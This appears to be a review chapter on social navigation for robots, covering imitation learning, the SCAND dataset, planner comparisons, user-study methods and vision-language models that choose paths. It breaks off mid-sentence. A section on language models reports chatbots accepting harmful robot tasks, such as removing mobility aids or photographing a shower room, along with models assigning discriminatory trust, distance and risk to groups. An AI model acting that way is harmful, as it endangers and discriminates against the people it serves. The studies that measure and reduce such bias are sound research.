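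The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy what the demonstrator did. For each recorded moment, training compares the policy's action with the demonstrator's and adjusts the policy to reduce the total error:

error = sum over moments of (policy's action − demonstrator's action)²

This works without a definition of politeness, but the policy only learns what to do in situations like the recorded ones. A small steering error can take the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went, where its next error is likely to be larger. Minimizing squared error also makes the policy average the demonstrators' choices. If half of them pass a standing person on the left and half on the right, the policy learns to drive straight at the person.

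Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the cost function that would make the demonstrated paths the best ones. Engineers still choose the features that might matter, such as the length of a path or whether it crosses a conversation, and the algorithm works out how much weight each one has. A common version relates a path's probability to its cost in the same way as the observer model for legible motion, but writes the cost as a weighted sum:

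P(path) ∝ exp(−(w₁ × f₁(path) + w₂ × f₂(path) + …))

Here each f is a feature and each w is its weight. The algorithm adjusts the weights until each feature's average under the model matches its average in the recordings.

In the corridor with two colleagues talking, the direct path had a private cost of 12 and a social cost of 10 × λ, and the way round cost 15. Suppose the recordings show nine people in ten going round. Under the model, going round is exp(10λ − 3) times as likely as going between the colleagues, which equals 9 when λ is about 0.52. If the way round in another corridor costs 20, the same λ predicts that about 94% of people would go between them. A policy cloned from recordings that mostly show people going round has no such basis for changing its route.

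The inferred weights depend on the list of features. Without a feature for conversations, the algorithm would have to account for the detours some other way, perhaps with a penalty for being in the middle of a corridor, and the robot would then avoid the middle of empty corridors too.

Henrik Kretzschmar and colleagues published an early navigation study of this kind in 2016. *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) notes that they learned a cost function from about an hour of human demonstrations. Their model treats going left and going right as separate choices, each with some natural variation, so it does not average them into a path that causes a collision. Mavrogiannis and colleagues list this study with three others that inferred what people seem to aim for when they walk and built planners on the result.

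### Driving a robot around a campus

Karnan and colleagues thought an hour of demonstrations was too little, so they created SCAND to provide more. Four people, including Karnan and Nair, used a joystick to steer two robots, the four-legged Spot and the wheeled Jackal, around the University of Texas at Austin while walking about two metres behind. They drove indoors and outdoors at busy times, including near the football stadium on two match days. They made 138 recordings, which cover 8.7 hours and 40 kilometres.

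The team used twelve labels to tag the situations in each recording. The most frequent are moving with the traffic (74 tags), using a pavement (57), passing a group in conversation (38), crossing a street (34) and going through a large crowd (27). Moving against the traffic and using stairs have 22 each, going around a vehicle 21, narrow doorways 15 and overtaking 14. Blind corners and crossing a queue have only six each, so a policy gets few chances to learn them. Other researchers have since written benchmark questions for VLMs about scenes from SCAND.

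The team took sixteen recordings of two drivers on the same route and trained a network to tell the drivers apart from ten seconds of data. It was right 74% of the time on recordings not used in training, compared with 50% for guessing. The team concludes that there is more than one polite way to drive. That is surely true, but the test used only four recordings, and the network may have used differences in speed or surroundings as well as manners.

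The team trained their cloned policy on Spot's recordings and compared it with move_base, a standard planner that finds a short route around obstacles and has no social rules. They measured how far each one's paths were from the human driver's using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any point on one path and the nearest point on the other. On recordings held back from training, the average distance was 1.25 for move_base and 0.26 for the cloned policy. The cloned policy had some advantage, since move_base's plan was one of its inputs.

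Fourteen people then met Spot indoors, once while standing in its way and once while walking towards it. On a five-point scale, they rated the cloned policy 4.39 for consideration and 4.71 for how safe they felt, compared with 2.86 and 2.89 for move_base. The differences are large, but both encounters involved one person and one robot, and the team says harder situations may need better learning algorithms.

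SCAND is less suitable for reinforcement learning because it contains no rewards. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) concludes that no existing dataset fully supports using deep reinforcement learning to train a policy for social settings from start to finish.

### Coded planners against learned ones

Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, asked how often a robot needs to learn manners. They replayed SCAND to four conventional planners, gave each a goal ten metres further along the human driver's route, and measured the Hausdorff distance between the planner's path and the driver's. The path planned by move_base stayed within a metre of the driver's in over 80% of scenarios.

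The other three planners had hand-coded norms. One surrounds each person with a Gaussian penalty, another adds a penalty based on human comfort, and the third adds penalties based on people's safety and whether they can see the robot. All three matched the human drivers less closely than move_base did. The team left every planner on its default settings, so tuning might have changed their ranking.

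The 80% figure probably overstates how polite the simple planner is. The one-metre margin is wide enough that a robot can brush past someone the driver gave room to and still count as a match. The measure also ignores speed, so a robot that rushes up to somebody can match a driver who slowed down. Many stretches of pavement are probably empty, so the planner can match the driver there without having to be polite to anyone.

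In about 5% of scenarios, the planners were more than three metres off. The team inspected 50 of these cases and found that many required reasoning that such planners lack. In one, the robot should have approached a queue slowly and expected people to make room. The team does not think tuning could fix these failures. Queues are also among the situations that SCAND covers least.

To test a learned planner in a new setting, the team recorded more demonstrations in a laboratory, with people meeting the robot head-on, crossing its path or being followed by it. The cloned policy had beaten move_base on SCAND's own test recordings, but it did much worse on the new ones, while move_base did about as well as before. A policy trained on one campus may therefore learn patterns specific to that campus more than it learns manners.

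The team then combined the two planners. A classifier estimates whether move_base's plan would be close to what a human would do. The robot follows the plan if so, and otherwise follows a cloned policy that the team trained only on cases where move_base's plan had differed from what the drivers did. In replayed recordings, this hybrid did about as well as the better of the two planners both on SCAND and in the laboratory.

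They also tried all three on real robots at two universities, with ten people in each situation. The table gives the average scores out of five on questions such as whether the robot kept a comfortable distance.

| Robot and situation | move_base | Cloned policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Jackal, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Jackal, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
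| Spot, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Spot, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The hybrid scored highest in four of the six rows and close to highest in the other two. On the Jackal, the cloned policy often failed to reach its goal or came so near a person or wall that the team had to intervene. On Spot, it scored lower than move_base in the head-on encounter, although Karnan and colleagues had found cloning clearly better on the same type of robot in a similar encounter. The two trials used different questions and buildings, so it's hard to say why the order reversed, but neither is a safe basis for a general claim that people prefer cloned manners.

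Coded and learned planners differ most in what an engineer can do after a failure. With a coded planner, the engineer can find and change the cost term that caused the trouble, and can expect the planner to behave the same way in the next building. With a cloned policy, the engineer usually records more demonstrations, which may not cover the next failure either. Raj and colleagues believe this is why most deployed service robots still run conventional planners. However, coded planners have no response to situations their designers left out, and demonstrations can supply some of what is missing.

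The hybrid seems the most sensible of these options, although its learned manners don't apply at close range. To prevent collisions, the team made the robot switch to move_base for a few seconds whenever it came too close to an obstacle, including a person. The learned policy can make the robot swerve early, but move_base handles the last part of a tight pass. The team also set the switching distance and delay by hand for each robot and location.

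### What demonstrations teach by accident

A policy learns every regularity in its demonstrations, including habits nobody meant to teach. Karnan and colleagues warn that the SCAND dataset comes from a single city and may contain regional habits, such as keeping right and overtaking on the left. An engineer who moves a robot trained on SCAND to Japan can at least notice this problem quickly.

Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, argue that imitating people doesn't make a robot fair, because people discriminate, often without intending to. If demonstrators keep further from some kinds of people than from others, a robot that imitates them well will too. Staged experiments and simulations avoid some bad habits but include too few kinds of people. A learning algorithm may also rely on age, race or gender because they happen to predict what the demonstrator did.

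Their remedy has two stages. During training, engineers give the robot social norms as well as demonstrations. After deployment, the robot monitors its own decisions for systematic differences between groups, warns its operators early, and updates its navigation model. They call this second stage relearning and think it is necessary because nobody can list in advance every unfair situation a robot will meet, and because most robots run a fixed model that can't correct itself.

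The argument about imitation is strong. The usual test rewards matching the driver's path, so a policy that copied the driver's prejudice would score better than one that did not. The problem would also be hard to detect with SCAND, which does not label the people in its scenes. But the evidence that Hurtado and colleagues cite comes mostly from other systems, such as vision software that makes more errors on pedestrians with darker skin. It does not show that a navigation policy has learned to treat groups differently. The policy cloned from SCAND had little opportunity to learn about skin colour because its only data on people came from a laser scanner, though it might still have recognised a wheelchair.

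Relearning would be difficult in practice. Suppose a robot passes one group at 1.0 metres on average and another at 0.8, with a typical spread of 0.4 metres in each. It would need about 60 passes per group for a good chance of detecting the difference, and it would have to record which group each passer-by seemed to belong to. It would also need a way to identify which differences are unfair. Hurtado and colleagues accept that no standard measure of fairness exists for navigation and that some differences are desirable. For example, a robot should probably leave more room for someone on crutches.

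### Language models that sort people

Language models also learn from what people have written. If such a model chooses a robot's actions, it may act on whatever its training text associates with a kind of person. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues tested this in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. Each of their prompts describes a robot's job and a person, and stops just before the robot's choice. They measured the probability that the model assigned to each option. In the prompts about distance, the person might be German, autistic or elderly, and the options are close, moderate and far.

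They ran the prompts on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, with labels for gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. The table shows some of the labels that led to an unfavourable answer.

| Choice | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| "Far" as the person's preferred distance | autistic | atheist, Jewish |
| Low trust in a co-worker | blind, mute, paralysed, "Gypsy" | Black, Chinese, American, nonspeaking and others |
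| High security risk | Iraqi | Palestinian, Muslim, Middle Eastern and others |
| Robot's facial expression | sadness for blind, paralysed and Palestinian people | disgust for Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Iraqi people |

When GPT-3.5 had to choose somebody to carry a heavy box, it favoured people without disabilities by 98 percentage points on average. The gap was similar for disabilities that have nothing to do with lifting, such as deafness.

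The results don't follow a single social ranking. Mistral 7B gave Americans low trust, and GPT-3.5 gave white and able-bodied people low priority for rescue. Small changes in wording also affected the results. Both models linked dirty rooms with "Gypsy", which many Romani people consider a slur, but not with "Romani". A robot's behavior could therefore depend on which word someone used in its records.

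Hundt and colleagues also asked four chatbots from December 2023 whether it was acceptable for a robot to do various harmful tasks. HuggingChat, running Llama 2, accepted ten of the tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. All four accepted moving people's mobility aids out of their reach without permission. They all rejected "sexual predation" by name, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat failed to apply the same norm when the task was described in ordinary-looking steps, and accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes.

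King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) calls robots that run on popular models "currently unsafe" for general use because it counts a model as unsafe after a single failure, as engineers would with an aircraft part. The study came out in a journal in October 2025, but its models date from 2022 and 2023, so it is weak evidence about how robots would behave with today's models.

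### Retests on newer models

The closest retest is *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It builds on a finding that Black pedestrians in the United States waited 32% longer than white ones for human drivers to let them cross. The team wrote 3,157 descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They then added one detail about the pedestrian at a time and asked four language models whether the car should stop.

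Qwen-3 stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as female and for 92% when the description left gender out or unclear. It stopped for only 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama 3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of those with each other disability label. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and the reported differences between groups were about half a percentage point. The paralysis figures need some caution because a model may have treated a description of a paralysed person walking into the road as contradictory, but that can't explain Qwen-3's result for women.

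The team also tested VLMs on photographs. They kept only images that a model had classified as showing a pedestrian who meant to cross and needed the car to stop, then compared the model's decisions with its estimates of the pedestrian's characteristics. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people it classified as having fair skin and for none it classified as having dark skin. This comparison is weaker than the one with text because the scenes differ in more than the pedestrian. The low overall stopping rates are at least as worrying, since even the best model typically stopped in about 30% of cases in which it had just classified stopping as necessary.

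GPT-4o refused to guess anyone's ethnicity or gender, so the team could not include it in the photograph test. A model that refuses may still be influenced by these traits. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids refusals by giving a model a picture of its user and then an unrelated task, such as writing a story or explaining a term. Every model tested, including GPT-5, answered differently for different groups of users, though the differences were smaller for proprietary models than for open ones. In Korpan (2025), *Encoding Inequity*, GPT-4o described its work as a caregiving robot slightly less positively for disabled people than for most other groups. Both tests measured what models write, so they can't show how far from a person a robot would stop.

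Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, tested a task closer to navigation, in which a robot had to deliver a confidential document to one of two equally distant personnel offices. One belonged to Tom, 25 and Asian, and the other to Mary, 55 and American. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently sent the robot to Mary, who therefore got the extra work. The team suggests that the models chose Mary because she seemed more experienced. Tom and Mary differed in age, gender and origin, so the test doesn't show which of these mattered.

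To remedy this, they randomise such details before the model sees them. They measure unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between the amounts of work given to two people in the same situation, so it is 0 when both get equal work and about 2.2 when one gets nine times as much. A privacy setting, ε (epsilon), controls the randomising. In a standard scheme for a detail with two possible values, the model receives the true value 73% of the time when ε is 1 and half the time when ε is 0. The choice between Tom and Mary became more even as ε fell, which suggests that the personal details had caused the imbalance.

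Filtering out personal details is more practical than relearning because it needs no record of how the robot has treated different groups. It works best when those details reach the model as text that software can alter. A VLM that steers by camera sees the person directly, so a text filter cannot hide them. Image descriptions can also reintroduce the details. Yoldas and colleagues found that the model describing their street scenes mentioned a pedestrian's gender 258 times, although the prompt did not request it. The robot also sometimes needs the information. If a filter hid the fact that somebody uses a wheelchair, the robot might leave that person too little room to get past.

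## How user studies judge a robot's behaviour

The fourteen people who rated Spot's cloned behaviour met the robot in person, while the 132 who judged *Legibot* watched videos. The viewpoint can change people's ratings even when the robot does the same thing. Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Point of View* by showing people identical robot paths from above and from a pedestrian's viewpoint.

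Twenty-four people, aged 27 on average, took part in a virtual reality study. In the scene, two groups of three pedestrians walked towards each other while a Toyota service robot drove through. Participants watched from overhead, from the viewpoint of the pedestrian nearest the robot's path, or from that of the group member furthest from it. The robot passed the nearest pedestrian at a distance of 0.95 metres and the furthest at about 2.5 metres.

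One path came from a standard planner and another from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which made the robot change lane earlier. In a third version, the robot followed the learned path but nodded at the participant from about 2.5 metres away while slowing to 60% of its normal speed. Each participant saw all nine combinations and rated the robot on eight adjectives, each on a seven-point scale. Warm, trustworthy, likeable and friendly made up a sociability score, while scary, creepy, uncanny and weird made up a disturbance score. The table gives the average sociability score first and the average disturbance score second.

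| Viewpoint | Standard planner | Learned policy | Learned policy with nod |
|---|---|---|---|
| From above | 3.90 / 2.39 | 3.99 / 2.31 | 3.99 / 2.07 |
| Furthest pedestrian | 3.96 / 2.29 | 4.00 / 1.92 | 4.71 / 2.47 |
| Nearest pedestrian | 3.15 / 2.80 | 3.50 / 2.51 | 4.48 / 2.91 |

Across the three behaviours, disturbance ratings averaged 2.74 from the nearest pedestrian's viewpoint, 2.26 from above and 2.23 from the furthest pedestrian's viewpoint. The nearest viewpoint was significantly more disturbing than the other two, though its score was well below the middle of the scale. The overhead and furthest scores were almost the same, which suggests that closeness to the robot mattered more than being immersed in the scene.

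The team concludes that sociability ratings made from an overhead view are not valid for people on the ground. The disturbance scores support a version of this claim, but the sociability ratings did not differ significantly between the overhead view (3.96) and the nearest pedestrian's view (3.71).

The study did not test why a path that looks polite from above feels more intrusive nearby, but a plausible explanation is that the nearest pedestrian has to guess when the approaching robot will turn. A viewer overhead can see every gap and can tell early that the robot will miss everyone. The ratings of the two paths without a nod fit this explanation. Both passed at the same distance and looked about equally sociable from above, but the nearest pedestrian preferred the one that changed lane earlier. An overhead rating also sums up the robot's effect on six people, although one of them feels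 most of the discomfort.

The nod raised sociability ratings by almost a full point from the nearest pedestrian's viewpoint but did not change them from overhead, so an engineer who tested it only from above would have dropped it. The nod did not make the robot seem less disturbing, so a friendly gesture is no substitute for leaving more room. The robot also slowed down whenever it nodded, and some of the improvement may have come from the lower speed.

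A virtual robot makes no motor noise and can't hit anyone, so the team expects that a real one might provoke stronger reactions. Participants who felt more anxious about dealing with robots rated the virtual one as less sociable, and this anxiety accounted for 39% of the variation between participants.

### Trials with people present

Francis and colleagues regard ratings from people who have directly experienced a robot as the gold standard, but the study's setting limits what they can show. Field studies in public places capture natural behaviour and rare events, but researchers can't repeat an encounter, and the studies are costly and sometimes dangerous. Longer deployments are easier in a building that the researchers partly control, and one at Google covered more than 3,000 kilometres. But people who share a building with a robot get used to it. Some teams reported that robots with a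 good safety record among their developers later collided with visitors, probably because the developers had unconsciously learned to keep out of the way.

In a laboratory, researchers can test two planners in the same encounter, but the instructions they give participants may change how people walk. As a compromise, some teams stage a loosely structured event, such as a "robot happy hour", and let the robot drive among the guests.

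Earlier studies took place in public settings and laboratories. According to a survey by Mavrogiannis and colleagues, the museum robot RHINO ran for 47 hours over six days and its successor MINERVA ran for two weeks. Both trials showed that a robot could work among the public, and researchers recorded what visitors thought of it. Laboratory studies compared particular behaviours, often with few people. One tested different passing distances with ten participants. A larger study, by some of the survey's authors, had 105 people walk near a robot in groups of three.

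The survey finds that much of the literature offers only demonstrations, which capture a small and biased sample of what happens in public. Even the more rigorous laboratory studies often use scenes that are too simple or too specific. In field studies, uncontrolled events make the results hard to interpret.

Most studies are also short. Francis and colleagues point out that people adjust quickly when they first meet a robot, which alone can improve measures such as travel time, and that they will behave differently again by the hundredth meeting. A ten-minute session therefore can't show whether people who like a robot at first will find it a nuisance when they pass it every day.

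Recent work still has these weaknesses. The volunteers in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) were young men from a mechanical engineering department who already trusted robots, and each met the robot alone, head-on. Adding prediction to two planners made no significant difference to their ratings of comfort, smoothness, distance or speed. Prediction may have added nothing, or these volunteers might have been comfortable with almost any competent robot. Some of them interpreted the robot's cautious stops as hesitation, so a stop intended as a courtesy can make a robot look confused.

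Studies of robots that use language models have also taken place mostly in laboratories. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of such studies, counts 58 laboratory experiments and 17 field deployments.

### Questionnaires and videos

Questionnaires can measure what a robot's sensors miss, such as whether someone felt rushed. But asking questions during an encounter disrupts it, and people answer long surveys less reliably. Francis and colleagues advise researchers to keep surveys short, test and revise them, and write answer options that fit the question. "How safe was the robot's motion?" should offer choices from "unsafe" to "safe" rather than degrees of agreement. Researchers should also check whether a survey gives stable results when they repeat it. Results also depend on who answers, since someone waiting for a parcel may approve of a fast robot that a passer-by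 finds unpleasant.

Video studies are somewhat less realistic than live ones but give researchers more control. *M2HRI* (2026) showed recordings to 105 online participants so that everyone would see the same interaction, with the same robot motion and timing. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), each participant watched ten clips of about ten seconds each, predicted what the robot would do next, and rated how much they would trust it around people.

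Video studies suit questions about legibility, because a viewer can guess a robot's next move from a screen. They are less suited to questions about comfort, because the robot can't come close to the viewer. Given the findings of the viewpoint study, it would make sense to film from the eye level of the person nearest the robot. Still pictures are further removed from the experience, so when Fang and colleagues compared a VLM's choices of path with those of 54 people, they tested agreement about routes drawn on an image.

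### Computed and learned measures

Researchers can calculate some measures directly from a robot's path. These are cheap and repeatable. A common one is success weighted by path length:

score = S × shortest length / max(actual length, shortest length)

Here S is 1 if the robot reaches its goal and 0 if not. Suppose the direct path through the corridor, between the two colleagues talking, is 12 metres long and the way round them is 15. The robot that interrupts the conversation scores 1, and the one that goes round scores 12/15, or 0.8. The formula measures efficiency correctly, but it gives the polite robot the lower score.

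Social measures can also miss differences that people notice. Personal-space compliance records how much of a path lies within a set distance of a person, often 0.5 metres. The two paths in the viewpoint study never came that close to anyone and had the same minimum distance, so both measures would score them the same, although the nearest pedestrian told them apart. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) also reports that minimum distance is not enough to measure comfort.

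Learned measures are models trained on human ratings to score new behaviour. Francis and colleagues judged in 2025 that these were not ready for general adoption, partly because none could score a whole task. They recommend using the methods in stages. Researchers can filter out bad policies with computed measures in simulation, then use learned measures to help refine the rest. Once the robot is reliable, they should test it with people using validated surveys. Francis and colleagues also recommend reporting the spread of results as well as averages, because an average can hide a few frightening encounters.

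Learned measures are improving, at least for short episodes. In *STARS*, Tsoi, Munje and colleagues (2026) trained a network to summarise how a robot and the people around it move over a few seconds. A simple classifier then predicted how people in virtual reality had rated the robot. On the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, their better version reached 0.80 for competence, 0.74 for surprise and 0.73 for clear intentions. With only 60 rated examples, the scores fell to 0.61, 0.44 and 0.60.

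*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) reports similar scores for competence (0.78) and intentions (0.75). It also uses its model to search for movements that should look more competent. People would still have to rate those movements, because such a search can find ones that the model scores too highly.

### Simulated pedestrians

Simulation avoids exposing people to an unreliable robot, but the results depend on how the simulated people move. Mavrogiannis and colleagues showed this by simulating a robot and 5 to 49 pedestrians crossing a circle six metres wide. When the pedestrians followed ORCA, a robot with no sensors reached its goal faster than one that ran ORCA, because the pedestrians kept out of its way. The robot without sensors collided in more than 70% of cases when the pedestrians followed the social force model.

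According to the survey, most recent work at the time used simulated ORCA pedestrians for both training and testing. A high score in such a crowd may mean only that the pedestrians were very accommodating. These pedestrians also all follow the same rule and know where everyone else is. Mavrogiannis and colleagues suggest mixing several models of walking and making some pedestrians inattentive or less willing to change course.

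Language models can add variety to simulations. In *SocRATES* (2024), a language model writes a script for each pedestrian, who might wait until the robot makes a certain gesture. *GROVE* (2026) turns a written description into a whole scene, although the social force model still helps move the pedestrians. But a plausible script is not evidence of how often or how long real people would wait for a gesture. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) says more generally that researchers must establish that a model's behaviour matches people's before using it to support claims about people.

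### Language models as raters

In *Few-Shot Inference of Human Perceptions of Robot Performance in Social Navigation Scenarios*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict people's ratings of a real robot. The robot guided 69 passers-by through university buildings, sometimes driving properly and sometimes, by design, spinning on the spot or going the wrong way. In 404 episodes, they rated its competence, how surprising it was and how clear its intentions were.

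The team gave the models eight seconds of positions and headings as text, along with some rated examples. The models had to predict whether each rating was high or low, and random guessing would be right half the time. The table compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with a random forest, a conventional learning method.

| Method and examples | Competence | Surprise | Clear intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 4 examples | 53% | 57% | 49% |
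| Random forest, 64 examples | 66% | 69% | 61% |
| Gemini, 4 examples | 67% | 65% | 65% |
| Gemini, 68 examples from other people | 72% | 70% | 69% |
| Gemini, 64 from others and 4 from the same person | 79% | 76% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 mini did about as well as Gemini, while Llama 3.2's accuracy was mostly close to chance. These older models were chosen partly for speed, so current ones may well do better. The four personal examples raised accuracy by six or seven percentage points, so a rating depends partly on who gives it. A benchmark can hide these differences between raters. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026), for example, leaves out actions on which its annotators disagreed.

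A model that often misjudges individuals might still rank two planners correctly. Suppose that it is right 72% of the time, whether the true rating is high or low. Then

predicted share of high ratings = 0.72 × true share + 0.28 × (1 − true share)

If people would rate one planner competent in 80% of runs and another in 60%, the model would predict about 63% and 54%. It would rank the planners correctly but shrink the gap from 20 points to 9, so the team would need about six times as many runs to detect the difference as reliably as with human ratings.

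More runs don't correct errors that favour one planner. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) repeated three user studies with language models. GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's in two of them (0.82 and 0.83), but no model did well in the third, which asked whether people judge robots and humans differently. The models also tended to rate behaviour as more desirable than people did. If a model overrated both planners equally, their ranking would not change, but if it missed what makes one of them creepy, it would favour that planner.

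That failure is a realistic concern. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) had language models fill in standard questionnaires about a conversation from the robot's side, then compared their answers with human ratings. Its subtitle, "Engagement Validity and the Strangeness Failure", indicates that the models did better on engagement than on strangeness. Strangeness is close to what the disturbance score in the viewpoint study measures.

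A VLM could also interpret people's actual reactions to a robot instead of predicting their ratings. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a VLM handled 14 of 17 cases correctly when the cue was a person's distance, but correctly described only 60% of 108 clips when the cue was gaze. An expert marked the answers, so the study doesn't show whether the people in the clips would have agreed.

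Zhang and colleagues' results are encouraging for building a guide robot that can detect whether its follower is satisfied. They are weaker evidence about manners, because spinning on the spot is a much cruder fault than passing too close, and the team left comfort and perceived safety for later work. The ratings also came only from the robot's users, not from the bystanders it passed. Researchers could test a model on bystanders by giving it the paths from the viewpoint study and asking it to rate them as the nearest pedestrian and then as the furthest. A list of coordinates somewhat resembles a view from above, so the model might well miss the extra discomfort of the person beside the robot.

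## A vision-language model that chooses a walking robot's path

A model that can evaluate a path after a robot has driven it might also help to choose one beforehand. *VLM-Social-Nav* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at this, using a small wheeled robot indoors. An object detector scans the camera images for people, gestures and doors. When it finds one, the system sends OpenAI's VLM GPT-4V the image, the robot's speed and heading, and a few rules, such as moving to the right when passing a person. The model must output a direction (left, straight or right) and a speed (slow down, speed up, constant or stop).

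The robot does not carry out this advice directly. The software turns it into a recommended speed, v*, and a recommended turning rate, ω* (omega), and adds a social term to the cost of every motion that the planner is considering:

total cost = α × goal cost + β × obstacle cost + γ × social cost

social cost = w₁ × |v − v\*| + w₂ × |ω − ω\*|

Here v and ω describe the candidate motion, and α, β, γ, w₁ and w₂ are weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot is driving straight at 0.28 metres per second, and the advice to slow down and go right becomes a speed of 0.18 metres per second with a right turn of 0.4 radians per second. With w₁ and w₂ at 1, continuing straight at the same speed has a social cost of 0.50, while turning right at 0.3 radians per second and slowing to 0.20 metres per second has a social cost of 0.12. If the turn adds 0.2 to the goal cost, the robot turns when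 γ is 1 but goes straight when γ is 0.5.

The team compared this system with the same planner minus the social term. In each of four scenes, seven people met each version three times and then rated it out of five. The table counts collisions in 21 runs, including those an operator stepped in to prevent.

| Scene | Collisions, planner alone | Collisions, with VLM | Rating, planner alone | Rating, with VLM |
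|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 6 | 3 | 3.99 | 4.31 |
| Head-on, person signals "stop" | 4 | 0 | 3.38 | 4.28 |
| Crossing paths | 4 | 1 | 3.57 | 4.35 |
| Narrow doorway | 8 | 2 | 3.59 | 4.04 |

The fall in collisions is the best evidence for the method. The average success rate also rose by 27 percentage points, but 25 of those points came from the stop signal, which the planner alone could not detect because it used only a laser scanner. In the doorway, the planner alone often froze, which looked much like waiting politely and may have helped its rating.

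Keeping right was also a rule in the prompt, so the head-on scene does not show that the model inferred the custom itself. But an engineer can change the rule by editing a sentence. *SocialNav-SUB* (2025) criticises the evaluation for covering only a few controlled scenarios. Each scenario involved one person, and Song and colleagues expected that "left" and "right" might be too crude for avoiding several groups.

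### Five steps to a path

Fang and colleagues had their VLM compare whole paths instead of recommending the next motion. They used the four-legged Spot, and their system works in five steps:

1. **Find the people.** A detector marks people in the camera image, a tracker follows them over the last 40 frames, and laser points show how far away each one is.
2. **Predict their movement.** A neural network generates 20 versions of how people might move over the next 2.4 seconds. The system adds these positions to its obstacle map, giving less weight to later moments.
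3. **Generate paths.** A route-finding algorithm plans from the robot to an intermediate point and from there to the goal. Repeating this with many well-spaced points produces a variety of collision-free paths. The system groups similar ones and keeps three to six.
4. **Choose a path.** The system draws these paths on the camera image and numbers them. The VLM describes each in one sentence, picks one and gives a one-sentence reason.
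5. **Walk it.** A fast controller uses points along the chosen path as short-term goals and adjusts the robot's velocity to avoid people. It is a version of ORCA in which the robot does more than half the avoiding when somebody walks straight at it.

The VLM therefore never has to work out where there is room to walk. When the team asked a VLM to draw a path itself, it often drew a straight line to the goal, regardless of obstacles or people.

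### Training a small model on a large one's choices

The team thought GPT-4o chose paths well, but it responded too slowly for a moving robot. They therefore trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5 with seven billion parameters, to reproduce GPT-4o's answers, a technique called distillation. The smaller model ran on a separate server and sent its answers to the robot.

The training images came from SCAND, the recordings of people steering robots around a campus in Texas. The team took one frame per second, dropped those without people, and generated candidate paths for the rest. GPT-4o then chose a path for each image, using depth information and detailed instructions about social norms. This gave 4,851 examples for training and 574 for validation. Qwen received only the colour image and a shorter prompt.

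Each recording also shows where a human driver went, but the team used this only to estimate the rough direction of the goal. The small model therefore learned to reproduce GPT-4o's judgments about politeness, including any mistakes. The validation examples have the same weakness, so they can measure how well Qwen imitates GPT-4o but not whether either model's choice is polite. Comparing the choices with the drivers' paths would have been a useful check, although drivers are not always polite either.

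Fine-tuning probably improved the small model. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several VLMs, without extra training, on choosing among 18 candidate paths in difficult campus scenes. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL chose paths that were on average 2.27 metres from a human operator's. The planner's own first choice was 1.64 metres off, and Gemini 3 Flash reduced that to 1.16. A small model without extra training can therefore choose worse paths than the planner would alone.

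### When the advice arrives late

GPT-4V took two to three seconds to answer in VLM-Social-Nav, so its advice could be based on a scene that had since changed. Smaller models answer faster, but there is still a delay. Cai and colleagues cite a lightweight model for social navigation that makes about 1.5 decisions per second, far fewer than the ten or so that a controller needs.

The usual solution is an asynchronous design, in which the VLM and the controller run in separate loops. The controller keeps using the VLM's last answer while the VLM works on the next one. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, the planner keeps producing new candidate paths during this time. When an answer arrives, the system looks for the current candidate closest to the path the VLM chose. If the VLM chose a path that passes a group on the left, that path may now start behind the robot, but one of the new candidates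 will probably pass on the left too.

Separating the loops speeds up the robot's movement but not its social judgement. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Traversability Representations for Adaptive Visual Navigation* (2026), it raised the number of path updates from 1.21 to 7.32 per second, but the VLM still ran only 1.21 times per second. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a controller that runs at 60 steps per second, with a VLM that takes 0.158 seconds on average. A robot can therefore quickly dodge someone who steps out in front of it, yet still walk between a photographer and their subject because the VLM has not yet processed the image that shows the photographer's camera.

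Peng and colleagues measured what happens when a robot follows a VLM's old advice too literally. They ran a four-wheeled robot on campus pavements while a VLM answered over a mobile network, usually after 1.5 to 3 seconds. An operator took over whenever the robot was about to leave the pavement, hit something or otherwise become unsafe. With the planner alone, the operator took over 3.49 times per 100 metres. The rate rose to 8.15 when the robot followed each VLM choice until the next one arrived. It fell to between 1.74 and 2.18 when the robot took the current candidate that best matched the VLM's choice, much as Spot did.

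The team did better still by letting old advice fade:

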